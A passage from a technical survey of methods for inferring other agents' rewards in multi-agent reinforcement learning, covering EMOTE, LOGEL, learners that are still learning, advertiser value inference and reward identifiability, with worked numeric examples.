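*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) falls between codes and reward weights. Its observer estimates the other agent's reward by translating that agent's situation into the observer's own terms. Suppose the observer collects red pellets and the other agent collects green ones. A network learns to turn the other agent's state s_i into an imagined state s_e, in which the observer would choose the action that the other agent took. The network changes as little as it can, so it should turn green pellets red and leave the walls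 alone.

The observer then assumes that the other agent values s_i as much as it would itself value s_e. This gives an estimate Q̂ of the other agent's action values, from which the reward follows:

R̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − γ · max Q̂(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Many rewards could explain the same behaviour, and the analogy picks out one of them, on the same scale as the observer's own. It can pick the wrong one. Suppose the observer values damage at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, and two teammates, with b = 0.2 and b = 0.45, always take the better action. Both always guard, so the observer will value Guard at 0.8 for both, although it is worth only 0.55 to the second.

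In two games where the observer could open a door for the other agent, EMOTE inferred similar rewards despite the different layouts. An earlier method inferred a strongly positive reward for pressing the door button in one game and a slightly negative one in the other. In the second game, observers using EMOTE opened the door about 40% of the time, compared with 17% for the earlier method. The differences were smaller in a game with three agents, where the observer was supposed to avoid taking the others' pellets. Observers using one version of EMOTE took about as many pellets as those using the best of three standard reward-inference methods, and observers using another version took slightly fewer.

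People can inspect the imagined states and sometimes spot a mistake. In the second door game, the network sometimes turned the button into one of the observer's own pellets, because the other agent kept walking towards the door behind it. Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to work poorly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the observer's or don't correspond to any of them.

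### Codes and reward weights compared

None of these studies tested a behaviour code against an explicit estimate of reward weights on the same task. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) comes closest. It compared a method that used a theory of mind to predict a human driver with a black-box model that learned to predict behaviour from data alone.

The theory of mind needed less data, at least when its assumptions were correct, and the results suggested that it might learn entirely from recordings made with other robot policies. The black-box model could fail to improve even with a lot of data if the data came from the wrong situations. These results come from a single driving task, and a black-box predictor isn't the same as a compact code. But codes, unlike surrogates, can be trained on recordings without reward labels. TALENTS could learn its clusters from recordings of people,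 whose rewards nobody knows.

Reward estimates should transfer better than learned codes when the rules change. The two teammates from the start of this section both attack 77% of the time. If the enemy again puts on armour that cuts damage to a quarter, the teammate with b = 0.8 and λ = 2 will attack half the time, and the one with b = 0.6 and λ = 6 only 18% of the time. A code learned without armour still gives 77% for both. An observer that knows b and λ will predict both correctly, but one that assumes λ = 2 for everyone will predict 50% for both.

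In the driving comparison, the theory of mind did transfer better to a new system, even when the human's behaviour differed substantially from that seen in training. Codes can also transfer if their training is varied enough, as the grid-world predictions in *Machine Theory of Mind* show, but Wang, Chuang and colleagues trained CooT separately for each kitchen. Reward estimates don't always transfer to new opponents either, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out.

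Only argument supports the claim that reward weights are easier to interpret than learned codes. A reader can understand a weight of 0.8 on damage directly, but has to compare a code's numbers with behaviour to learn what they mean. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted LIAM's codes, each partner policy appeared in several clusters, perhaps because the codes also reflected colours and messages. Named weights can also mislead, as when MIRL-ToM's estimates implied that the Medic valued waiting. None of these studies tested whether people understand an agent better from its weights than from examples of its behaviour.

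Both approaches have passed only mild tests with partners unlike those in training. CooT's new partners had rewards from the same pool as its training partners. Its return in Coordination Ring fell by 24% when the researchers cut the number of training partners from 36 to 12. The TALENTS researchers expect their agent to generalise only to partners that behave like those in its data. When Lee and Kwon tested outside the training range, they changed the size of known weights but added no new components.

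A component missing from the list would cause problems for both learned codes and reward estimates. For the earlier teammate that dislikes using ammunition, a code would record the right attack rate and the wrong estimate of b would reproduce it, but both would predict the wrong rate once ammunition became free.

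## Observed agents that are still learning

An observer using methods that assume an agent has finished learning can mistake a learner's inexperience for a preference. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random mistakes, but a learner can keep making the same kind of mistake for hundreds of rounds, for example if it starts out with a habit of guarding. The longer the observer watches during that time, the more confident it becomes in the wrong reward weights.

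The changes in a learner's behaviour are often a better guide than the behaviour itself. Suppose the teammate attacks with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is the one number it adjusts as it learns. It starts at θ = 0, so it attacks half the time. The gradient of its expected reward with respect to θ is

P(1 − P)(2b − 1)

which is 0.15 for b = 0.8. If the teammate takes one step of size 1 along this gradient, θ rises to 0.15 and the attack rate to 53.7%. An observer that treats the new rate as settled, with λ = 2, will estimate b at 0.54. An observer that knows the update rule can divide the change of 0.15 by P(1 − P) = 0.25, which gives 2b − 1 = 0.6 and so b = 0.8.

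However, small changes are hard to measure. To bring the typical error in b down to 0.1, the observer would have to watch the teammate for about 3,200 rounds before the update and another 3,200 after it. With a settled teammate, about 35 rounds would be enough. Bigger steps make the change easier to measure, and the observer can also combine many updates.

### Learning from a learner

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, introduced the problem of inferring a reward from a sequence of improving policies. They assume that the learner likes to keep its choices varied and so adds a bonus for randomness to its reward. At each update it works out the value Q(s,a) of every action under its old policy π, including this bonus at later steps, and then adopts the new policy

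π_new(a | s) ∝ exp(λQ(s,a))

The observer can work backwards from two successive policies. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = (1/λ) ln π_new(a | s) + g(s), where g(s) is the same for every action in a state. But Q(s,a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on with the old policy. Putting the two together gives

R(s,a) = (1/λ) ln π_new(a | s) + (γ/λ) E[KL(π, π_new)] + g(s) − γE[g(s′)]

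KL(π, π_new) measures how far the old policy is from the new one in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. If the learner has stopped changing, the KL term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a settled Boltzmann-rational agent. While the learner is still changing, the term corrects for its having valued its actions under the old policy. The observer can't determine g, but g only moves reward between one state and the next, which doesn't affect the learner's updates.

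Jacq and colleagues tested the method on learners that used several reinforcement learning algorithms. An observer that trained on the recovered reward could outperform the learner it had watched, which would not be expected of an observer that copied the learner's policy.

The assumed update is large. In the running example there is no next state to plan for, so a learner that updates this way would reach its final attack rate of 77% in one update from any starting point. Many real algorithms take small steps, and some steps make the policy worse. Ramponi and colleagues designed their method, LOGEL, for learners that use such algorithms.

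### Recovering the weights from gradient steps

LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known components, with weights B. Let θ now stand for all the adjustable parameters of the learner's policy, and let ψ(θ) list the discounted total of each component that the policy can expect to collect. The learner's expected reward is then ψ(θ) · B. The Jacobian ∇ψ is a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each component, and its entries show how much each total changes as each parameter increases. A learner that follows the gradient makes the update

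θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t ∇ψ_t B

where α_t is the step size. If the observer knows everything here except B, it can look for the weights that come closest to explaining all m of the observed changes Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t:

minimise Σ_t ‖Δ_t − α_t ∇ψ_t B‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the usual least-squares solution,

B = (Σ_t α_t² ∇ψ_tᵀ ∇ψ_t)⁻¹ (Σ_t α_t ∇ψ_tᵀ Δ_t)

Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 1 unit of safety, and raising the second by one unit adds 2 units of damage, so the Jacobian has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a step size of 0.1, the observer sees the parameters change by 0.03 and 0.14. The matrix to invert has 0.01 and 0.04 on its diagonal, and the right-hand vector is (0.003, 0.028). Dividing gives weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on damage. The second parameter moved almost five times as far as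 the first partly because it has twice the effect, so the weight on damage is only a little over twice the weight on safety.

The matrix has an inverse only if the components' gradients are linearly independent. The teammate in the running example has one parameter, and raising it increases damage by as much as it reduces safety. Its updates depend only on the difference between the two weights, so the observer can find b only because it assumes the weights sum to one. When the matrix is close to having no inverse, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to keep the solution stable.

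### Working from trajectories alone

An observer rarely sees a learner's parameters. The full version of LOGEL starts from batches of trajectories, one batch for each stage of learning, and works as follows:

1. For each batch, fit a policy to the recorded actions by behavioural cloning. This gives an estimate of θ at each stage.
2. Estimate each Jacobian from the same trajectories.
3. Guess the weights, and for each update find the step size that best explains the change. If g is the gradient ∇ψ_t B under the current weights, this is (g · Δ_t)/(g · g), or a small positive number if that is larger.
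4. Hold the step sizes fixed and solve for the weights by least squares. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Fitting the whole learning process at once would be more direct, but Ramponi and colleagues consider it impractical because the observer would have to differentiate through every update.

When the step sizes are unknown, the size of the weights cannot be determined either. In the worked update, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 with a step of 0.1 fit exactly as well as weights of 0.6 and 1.4 with a step of 0.05. The ratio between the weights can still be recovered, which is enough for many purposes. Ramponi and colleagues rescaled both sets of weights before comparing them.

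Their error bound for known policies shows how much data the method needs. With d policy parameters, q reward components, m updates and n trajectories per policy, and leaving out constants, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

√(dq/n) · (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq))

More updates shrink only the first term in the brackets. In theory, watching a learner for longer can't make up for having too few trajectories at each stage, because noise in the Jacobian biases the solution. In the experiments, this bias did little harm.

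Those experiments began in a grid world with five kinds of area, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 to the learner. The observer recovered these weights from a single update when it had enough trajectories, but needed several updates when it had only five trajectories of 20 steps per policy. The next experiments used four learners, including some that don't explicitly follow a gradient, and estimated their policies from behaviour. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four. The method from *Learning from a Learner* failed on the learner that followed the gradient and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others.

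They also tested both methods on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. LOGEL found rewards that trained good policies for both, although the arm learned more slowly with the inferred reward than with the true one. The earlier method found no useful reward for the hopper. But LOGEL had an easier task, because the researchers gave it a short list of suitable reward components, while the earlier method had to learn a neural network reward from scratch. Both methods used only the last ten of the 20 recorded updates because the first ten were too noisy, so the test left out the early mistakes, which may in principle be the most informative part of learning.

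### Learners whose policy changes after every episode

LOGEL needs a batch of trajectories from each policy, but a learner may update after every episode, which leaves only one trajectory per policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups neighbouring episodes into bundles and fits one policy to each bundle. It then trains a neural network to give each state a reward that explains the change from one bundle's policy to the next. The observer doesn't need a list of reward components, but does need to know the learner's step size.

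A large bundle of episodes gives a less noisy estimate of the policy but mixes behaviour from different stages of learning. The researchers prove a bound that captures this trade-off, but it is too loose to explain their results. With their discount factor of 0.999 and bundles of 15 episodes, the bound is informative only if the policy changes by less than about 0.00002 between episodes. A learner that goes from choosing randomly among three actions to consistently choosing one in 5,000 episodes has to change faster than that on average.

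The method worked fairly well on a 7 × 7 grid, where the learner earned 20 for reaching the far corner and lost between 2 and 5 on other squares. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner. The first 750 of the 5,000 episodes were enough to infer the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited.

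Two networks with different parameters can behave identically, so a difference between two fitted policies may come from the fitting rather than the learner. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each fit from the previous one and using only the last layer of the network. The choice of network still mattered. With 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the learner's 16, the results were as good as before, but with 32 the new policy earned only 46.9.

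### What an observer can guarantee

These methods all depend on a particular update rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer if it knows only how well the learner does in the long run. The paper starts with a learner that faces the same choice in every round, with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner's regret after T rounds is the total reward it would have earned by always taking the best action minus the total it did earn. A no-regret learner's regret stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T.

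An observer can find out what is best for such a learner with a very simple rule. After each round, it predicts a reward of 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for all the others. Acting on this prediction means copying the learner one round late. The observer's first action is a guess and costs at most 1, and each later action costs what it cost the learner a round earlier. The total loss is therefore at most

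1 + f(T)

If a teammate with b = 0.8 guards 20 times before it settles on attacking, its regret is 20 × 0.6 = 12, and the observer loses at most 13 however long the game lasts.

When there are several states, the observer can remember the learner's last action in each one, and the researchers give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. This extension seems to work only if the observer can undo its mistakes. Suppose the first action leads permanently to one of two rooms, one where every step earns 1 and one where every step earns 0. A learner that picks the right room has no regret, but an observer that has to guess before seeing that choice may earn nothing for the whole episode.

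An observer can know which action is best for a learner without knowing the learner's reward. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the size of a no-regret learner's preferences. Their proof uses a learner that takes the same action in every round. It has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, and it also has no regret if all actions are worth the same. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so its error in at least one of them never falls below a fixed amount per round. In the running example, a guess of 0.75 for a teammate that always attacks may be wrong by 0.25, and more watching won't help unless the observer can also change the learner's rewards.

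The same gap matters to an agent that wants to influence a learner. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player that tries to steer an opponent with unknown payoffs to the outcome best for the player. They prove that the player can't do this in general if it knows only that the opponent is a no-regret learner.

### Learners that keep making mistakes

An observer can recover more from a learner that never entirely stops choosing worse actions. The 2026 work considers a learner that chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on its current reward estimate, which gets closer to the truth over time. This isn't a no-regret learner. With b = 0.8 and λ = 2, a teammate still guards in 23% of rounds even after it knows the reward exactly, losing an average of about 0.14 per round. But the observer can infer from those guards how much worse Guard is.

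The researchers' method is to count how often the learner has taken each action and find the reward for which a Boltzmann-rational agent would act with those frequencies. If p(a) is the share of action a so far, the estimate is

R(a) = (1/λ) · (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions) + constant

The constant is necessary because adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's behaviour. In the running example, the two values add up to 1, so with λ = 2 and an attack rate of P, the formula reduces to b = 0.5 + 0.25 ln(P/(1 − P)).

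This method includes the early mistakes in the average and relies on later behaviour to outweigh them. Suppose the teammate attacks half the time for 50 rounds and 77% of the time after that. The estimate will typically be about 0.64 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.80 after 5,000. Dropping the first 50 rounds would give an accurate estimate sooner, but the observer would have to know when the learning stopped.

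The researchers prove that if the learner's total error over T rounds grows no faster than √T, then with high probability the observer's total error grows no faster than √(T log T). The observer's average error therefore shrinks towards zero. With several states, a similar bound applies to the estimated action values, giving more weight to states the learner visits often.

Both bounds apply only once the learner has tried every action, and both contain a factor of one over the probability of the rarest action. For a teammate with b = 0.8, that factor is about 4 at λ = 2 and about 400 at λ = 10. A more consistent learner is therefore harder to read in this respect, because its behaviour rarely reveals how it values the alternative. The observer also has to know λ.

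The researchers conjecture that a better method exists, one that would keep the total KL divergence between the predicted and true Boltzmann policies below the order of λ√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. They conjecture a similar bound for several states, with a factor that grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Neither conjecture has been proved or disproved. If they hold, the observer could also find the best action with a bounded loss. The averaging method already gives a weaker version of this guarantee, because an observer that knows every reward to within e will choose an action within 2e of the best. The conjectured bounds would remove the penalty for rare actions.

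### Ranges of values for bidders who learn

An observer can also learn something about the size of a no-regret learner's preferences from its mistakes, if the observer can bound its regret. Suppose a teammate has guarded in 10% of rounds, and its average regret is at most 0.02. If b is above one half, each guard earns it 2b − 1 less than an attack would, so 0.1 × (2b − 1) can be at most 0.02 and b can be at most 0.6. If b is below one half, the attacks are the mistakes, and the same reasoning shows that b is at least about 0.49. The observer can therefore place b between about 0.49 and 0.6 without knowing how the teammate learns.

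Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this idea to infer what advertisers think a click is worth. In the auctions they studied, advertisers bid for places next to search results, better places bring more clicks, and an advertiser pays for each click the lowest bid that would have kept its place. For any fixed bid b′ that the advertiser could have made throughout, let ΔP be the resulting change in its average number of clicks per auction and ΔC the change in its average payment. If its value per click is v and its average regret is at most ε, then for every b′

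v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 5 cents more. With no regret, the advertiser's value per click is at most $2.50, since otherwise the higher bid would have been more profitable. If a lower bid would have lost 0.02 clicks and saved 3 cents, the value must be at least $1.50. Allowing a regret of 1 cent widens the range to between $1 and $3. An advertiser that is still experimenting may bid so erratically that no value fits at zero regret. The smallest regret at which some value fits then indicates how far its bidding is from settled.

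The calculation doesn't assume that advertisers predict each other correctly, unlike the equilibrium rules in earlier methods. Even so, under mild conditions, its error shrinks with the number of auctions almost as fast as the error of those methods.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertisers who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. For each advertisement, the researchers inferred the value that gave the least regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, nearly 30% of advertisements had almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which suggests that much of the bidding was still in a learning phase. Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value on average, and slightly less where regret was higher.

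Nobody knows these advertisers' true values, so the accuracy of the 60% figure depends on the rule for choosing a value from the range. Picking the value with the least regret amounts to assuming that each advertiser learned as well as its bids allow. The method also assumes that values stayed the same all week. A few advertisements appeared to have bids above their value, and the researchers suggest that a market shock may have changed what clicks on them were worth.

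### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, one agent's policy can shift because the others have changed. In the version of the running example where Attack does damage only if both players attack, the value of attacking depends on how often the partner attacks. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 for a teammate with b = 0.8 that currently attacks half the time.

| Partner's attack rate | Change in θ | b inferred without the partner | b inferred with the partner |
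|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

An observer that ignores the partner will again mistake a change in the teammate's circumstances for a change in its reward.

*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to this situation. Every agent both learns and observes the others. Each evaluates its actions while the others hold their policies fixed, and then all update at once. An update may leave an agent worse off, since the others' policies have changed too. The inference still works because it depends only on how each agent computes its update, not on whether the update helps.

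From one update, an observer can recover another agent's reward only as an average over what the others were doing at the time, and only up to the unknown function g. While the agents are still learning, their behaviour changes, so the observer gets several different averages, which a settled pair would not provide. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.8 for attacking together and a reward of 0.53 for attacking whatever the partner does look the same when the partner attacks 66% of the time. If the partner attacked only 25% of the time at an earlier stage, the first reward would average 0.20 then, while the second would still be 0.53.

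Observers can also check their estimates by predicting the next update. Caliskan and colleagues prove that if the predicted log-probability of every action is within δ of the true one, the averaged reward is within δ(1 + γ)/λ of its true value, apart from g.

In their small experiments, two agents crossed a 3 × 3 grid, with rewards that depended on their distance from the goal and from each other. The average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.54 when both agents had the same kind of reward and 0.44 when one was rewarded for staying close and the other for keeping away. As a baseline, the researchers compared the rewards inferred for one kind of agent with the true rewards of the other kind, which gave correlations of 0.40 and 0.32, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the correct pairs. Much of the correlation therefore comes from what the two kinds of reward have in common,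 and the method is only moderately good at distinguishing them.

*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses the other agents' actions more directly to infer the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, such as a hidden system of tolls or subsidies. For a candidate rule, it calculates what each agent would have earned from every action in each round, given what the others did. It uses these payoffs to update a score for each action, predicts the agent's next choice from the scores, and adjusts the rule to make the recorded choices more probable. In the joint-attack game, a round in which the partner attacks should raise the teammate's score for Attack, and a round in which the partner guards should lower it. The observer can then compare how the teammate behaves after each kind of round.

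An and Du prove that, under their model of how agents choose, the data can identify differences between payoffs but not their absolute level. In simulations, the method worked with up to about a hundred participants. It still requires a model of how the agents learn.

### Learning or a change of reward

An agent's reward may also change, for instance when a driver who was in a hurry is no longer late. If a teammate is attacking more often because it is learning, its early behaviour is useful evidence about the same b, and the increase should stop once it has learned. If b is changing, the early behaviour is out of date, and the observer has no reason to expect the increase to stop at any particular point.

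Choices in a single repeated situation can't distinguish learning from a change in b. Suppose the attack rate rises from 50% to 77%. This could be a learner with b = 0.8 or a settled teammate whose b moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Any other sequence of attack rates is just as ambiguous, because for each rate there is a value of b at which a settled Boltzmann-rational agent would attack at that rate. A test based on regret doesn't help, since a teammate with b = 0.5 has no regret whatever it does. A sliding window over recent behaviour, which STUN uses for partners whose reward may change, tracks both kinds of change but can't distinguish them.

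The observer can do better if it knows how the agent learns. In the worked LOGEL example, suppose a second update with the same Jacobian and step size changes the parameters by 0.07 and 0.06. This update alone implies weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Fitting both updates with one set of weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, which predicts changes of 0.05 and 0.10 and matches neither update. If a misfit like this is larger than noise can explain, it is evidence that the weights have changed. It could also mean that the learner doesn't follow the gradient, or that a partner's behaviour changed the Jacobian without the observer noticing.

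An agent that settles and then starts to change again is easier to interpret. Once a gradient learner has reached its best policy, the gradient is zero and the policy stops changing. If the policy changes again while the environment and the other agents remain the same, a new reward is the natural explanation. But as Sivakumar and colleagues point out, an observer can't easily tell whether a policy is fixed, and a slow learner may look settled for a long time.

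## What behaviour leaves undetermined about rewards

Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited observation of a settled agent can't fully determine its reward. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Otherwise, more data can only narrow the estimate to a set of rewards that the observer can't tell apart.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

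The table uses the version of the running example in which Attack does damage only if both players attack. It gives the reward of a teammate with b = 0.8 in each outcome, and three altered versions of that reward.

| Outcome | Original | Plus 1 everywhere | Doubled | Minus 1 when the observer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Only the teammate attacks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
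| Only the observer attacks | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both guard | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain from attacking if the observer attacks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gain from attacking if the observer guards | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

A Boltzmann-rational teammate's choice depends only on its gain from attacking, multiplied by λ. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change that gain. Subtracting 1 whenever the observer attacks doesn't change it either, because the teammate loses that amount whatever it does. Its choices therefore can't show whether it dislikes, for example, the noise of the observer's gun. *Decomposition of games* (2019) calls payoffs that depend only on the other players' actions "nonstrategic".

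If λ stays at 2 and the observer always attacks, doubling the reward raises the teammate's attack rate from 77% to 92%. But if λ is 1 instead, the doubled reward gives a rate of 77% again, so an observer that doesn't know λ can recover the reward only up to a positive factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends its guarantees for using a reward in new environments to cases where the guess at λ is wrong, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the observed agent is.

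Games with several states allow one more change, known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and replaces the reward with

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 1 at the front line and 0 at the base, and γ = 0.9. The altered reward then adds 0.9 for walking from the base to the front, and subtracts 0.1 for each further step spent there and 1 for walking back. A teammate that goes to the front and stays gains 0.9 and then loses a discounted total of 0.9. One that turns back at once also loses 0.9 after discounting. The discounted changes add up to zero on every route from the base, so the teammate behaves as before, although the altered reward makes it look as if it enjoys the walk.

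### From action frequencies to reward weights

How much the observer can recover depends on how many independent facts the action frequencies contain. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* sets this out for a Boltzmann-rational player. Let ψ(a) list how much of each reward component the player can expect from action a, averaged over what the observer does. The player then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(λψ(a) · B). Dividing by the probability of a baseline action a₀ and taking logarithms gives

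(ψ(a) − ψ(a₀)) · B = (1/λ) ln(P(a) / P(a₀))

Each action except the baseline gives one such equation, so a player with m actions supplies at most m − 1. If the observer knows λ and the components, only the weights B are unknown. They have a unique solution exactly when the rank of the system, the number of independent equations, equals the number of weights.

Suppose the teammate has three weights, on safety, damage and saving ammunition. Guard yields 1 unit of safety, while Attack yields 1 unit of damage and uses 1 unit of ammunition. With λ = 2 and an attack rate of 77%, the only equation is

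B_damage − B_safety − B_ammunition = 0.6

The table shows three of its infinitely many solutions, with the attack rates they predict in two new situations.

| Safety | Damage | Ammunition | Attack rate now | If ammunition is free | If armour cuts damage to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 77% | 77% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 77% | 83% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 77% | 88% | 43% |

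If the observer also assumes that the weights sum to one, it has two equations, which fix the weight on damage at 0.8 but not how the remaining 0.2 is split between safety and ammunition. A third action would help only if it combined the components in different proportions. A weaker attack that yields half a unit of safety and half a unit of damage, and uses half a unit of ammunition, would only give one of the existing equations, halved.

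The observer may not need to know every weight. With armour, the split between safety and ammunition doesn't affect the prediction, so all solutions that sum to one predict an attack rate of 50%. If ammunition is free, the prediction depends on the split. In general, a prediction is safe if the new equation is a combination of those the observer already has. Villin and colleagues apply the same idea to whole environments, showing that a reward transfers if the old environment revealed the parts of the reward that matter in the new one.

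Successful imitation doesn't show that the inferred reward weights are right either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2004 proof by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that an observer can imitate an agent by matching the agent's expected total of each reward component. Those totals don't determine the weights.

### Reporting every compatible reward

An observer can report the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, instead of picking one. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows how large this set can be in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each hunt stag or hare. In the paper's numerical example, both earn 3 if they both hunt stag, both earn 1 if they both hunt hare, and neither earns anything if they choose differently.

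Suppose the observer sees both players hunt stag and assumes that this is a Nash equilibrium. The observer learns only that neither player would gain if only that player switched to hare. The table gives player 1's payoffs in the true game and in two others that fit this observation equally well.

| Outcome | True game | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
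| Only player 1 hunts stag | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Only player 1 hunts hare | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Player 1's best choice if player 2 hunts hare | Hare | Stag | Stag |

Boltzmann-rational players reveal more because they sometimes choose the worse action. With rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1, the two players hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time, respectively. An observer who knows those parameters and that the game is symmetric can combine the two frequencies to find that stag is worth about 3 more than hare when the other player hunts stag, and about 1 less when the other player hunts hare. These differences rule out both alternatives.

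This depends largely on symmetry, without which each player's behaviour gives only one equation for two unknown differences. The gap widens in larger games. Two players with five actions each give eight independent frequencies in total, while a single payoff table has 25 entries. Freihaut and Ramponi find that the ambiguity shrinks to an additive constant if the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each player's action.

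The set itself can be hard to estimate. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study players in equilibrium and point out that a payoff of zero for everything fits any behaviour. They also find that a slight change in behaviour can change the set abruptly. In the basic running example, a perfectly rational teammate that always attacks must have b of at least 0.5. If it guards even once in a million rounds, it must be indifferent, so b is exactly 0.5. A realistic recording can't distinguish these two teammates. The researchers prove that the set can be estimated if every action in use has some minimum probability, or if the observer allows for slightly suboptimal play.

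*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the abrupt change by assuming Boltzmann-rational players. It studies zero-sum games, in which both players' action frequencies constrain the same payoffs. With m and n actions, the observer gets m + n − 2 equations, and the weights are unique exactly when the rank of the combined system equals the number of weights. If they are unique, the observer estimates the frequencies and solves for the weights by least squares. Otherwise, the observer keeps every choice of weights that nearly satisfies the equations and stays within a size limit, without which the set would extend infinitely. The distance between the estimated set and the true one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed rounds.

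However, the set doesn't shrink to a point. For the teammate with three weights, after 100 rounds the observer can place B_damage − B_safety − B_ammunition in a band about 0.47 wide, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 rounds the band is 0.05 wide, but the observer still can't tell which weights within it are the teammate's.

Barbara and colleagues argue that keeping the set is useful because no one has to choose between its members until the choice is needed. If the three weights are non-negative and sum to one, the attack rate with free ammunition must be between 77% and 83%, and an observer may be able to plan for that whole range.

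### Which changes in a game add information

Observing the same agent in changed conditions adds equations, but different changes resolve different ambiguities. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) analyses firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. A firm's choices combine current profit with the value of future states, as in the shaping example, and also average over what rivals do. A change in how actions affect future states helps separate current profit from future value, but it cannot replace a change in rivals' behaviour, which helps undo the averaging, or be replaced by one.

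For M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, an observer that places no restrictions on the payoffs needs at least two transition rules and

(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

different patterns of rival behaviour to recover the payoffs up to a constant. (B here is a count, not the reward weights.) With two states and one rival that either enters or stays out, that makes three patterns.

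Meeting this requirement isn't enough if the patterns are too similar. For example, an observer can estimate how much more a teammate gains from attacking together than from attacking alone. It measures the teammate's gain from attacking at two of the observer's own attack rates, then divides the difference in gain by the difference in rates. If each measured gain has a typical error of 0.02, the estimate has a typical error of about 0.06 when the observer attacks 25% and then 75% of the time, but about 2.8 when the rates are 50% and 51%.

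Liu and Lin show that when rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, an observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. They applied the analysis to American Airlines' decisions on 241 US routes where Southwest also appeared. Southwest was active in 95% of the observations, so the data provide little evidence of what American would do without it. Even for the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs, the uncertainty was about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

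### Liking the task or valuing the other's gain

An agent that helps another may like the task itself or may care about the other's gain. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent in a group of n an intrinsic reward r_i and an altruism weight, written ρ_i here. Its full reward is

R_i(s, all actions) = r_i(s,a_i) + (ρ_i / (n − 1)) · Σ_{k≠i} r_k(s,a_k)

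An agent with ρ = 0 ignores the others' rewards, one with ρ = 1 values their average reward as much as its own, and one with ρ = −1 values a drop in their average reward as much as an equal rise in its own. If every agent has ρ = −1, the game is zero-sum, and if every agent has ρ = n − 1, they all share one goal.

In this model, the other agents' rewards depend only on the state and their own actions. In a single round, an agent's action could not change those rewards, so altruism would be a nonstrategic term and would not affect its behaviour. Altruism affects behaviour only when an agent can change the state the others will face.

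Suppose a cook can pass an onion or rest. Passing has intrinsic value t to the cook and lets its partner earn a later reward with discounted value g, so passing is worth t + ρg more to the cook than resting. If g = 1 and a cook with λ = 2 passes 77% of the time, the observer learns only that t + ρ = 0.6.

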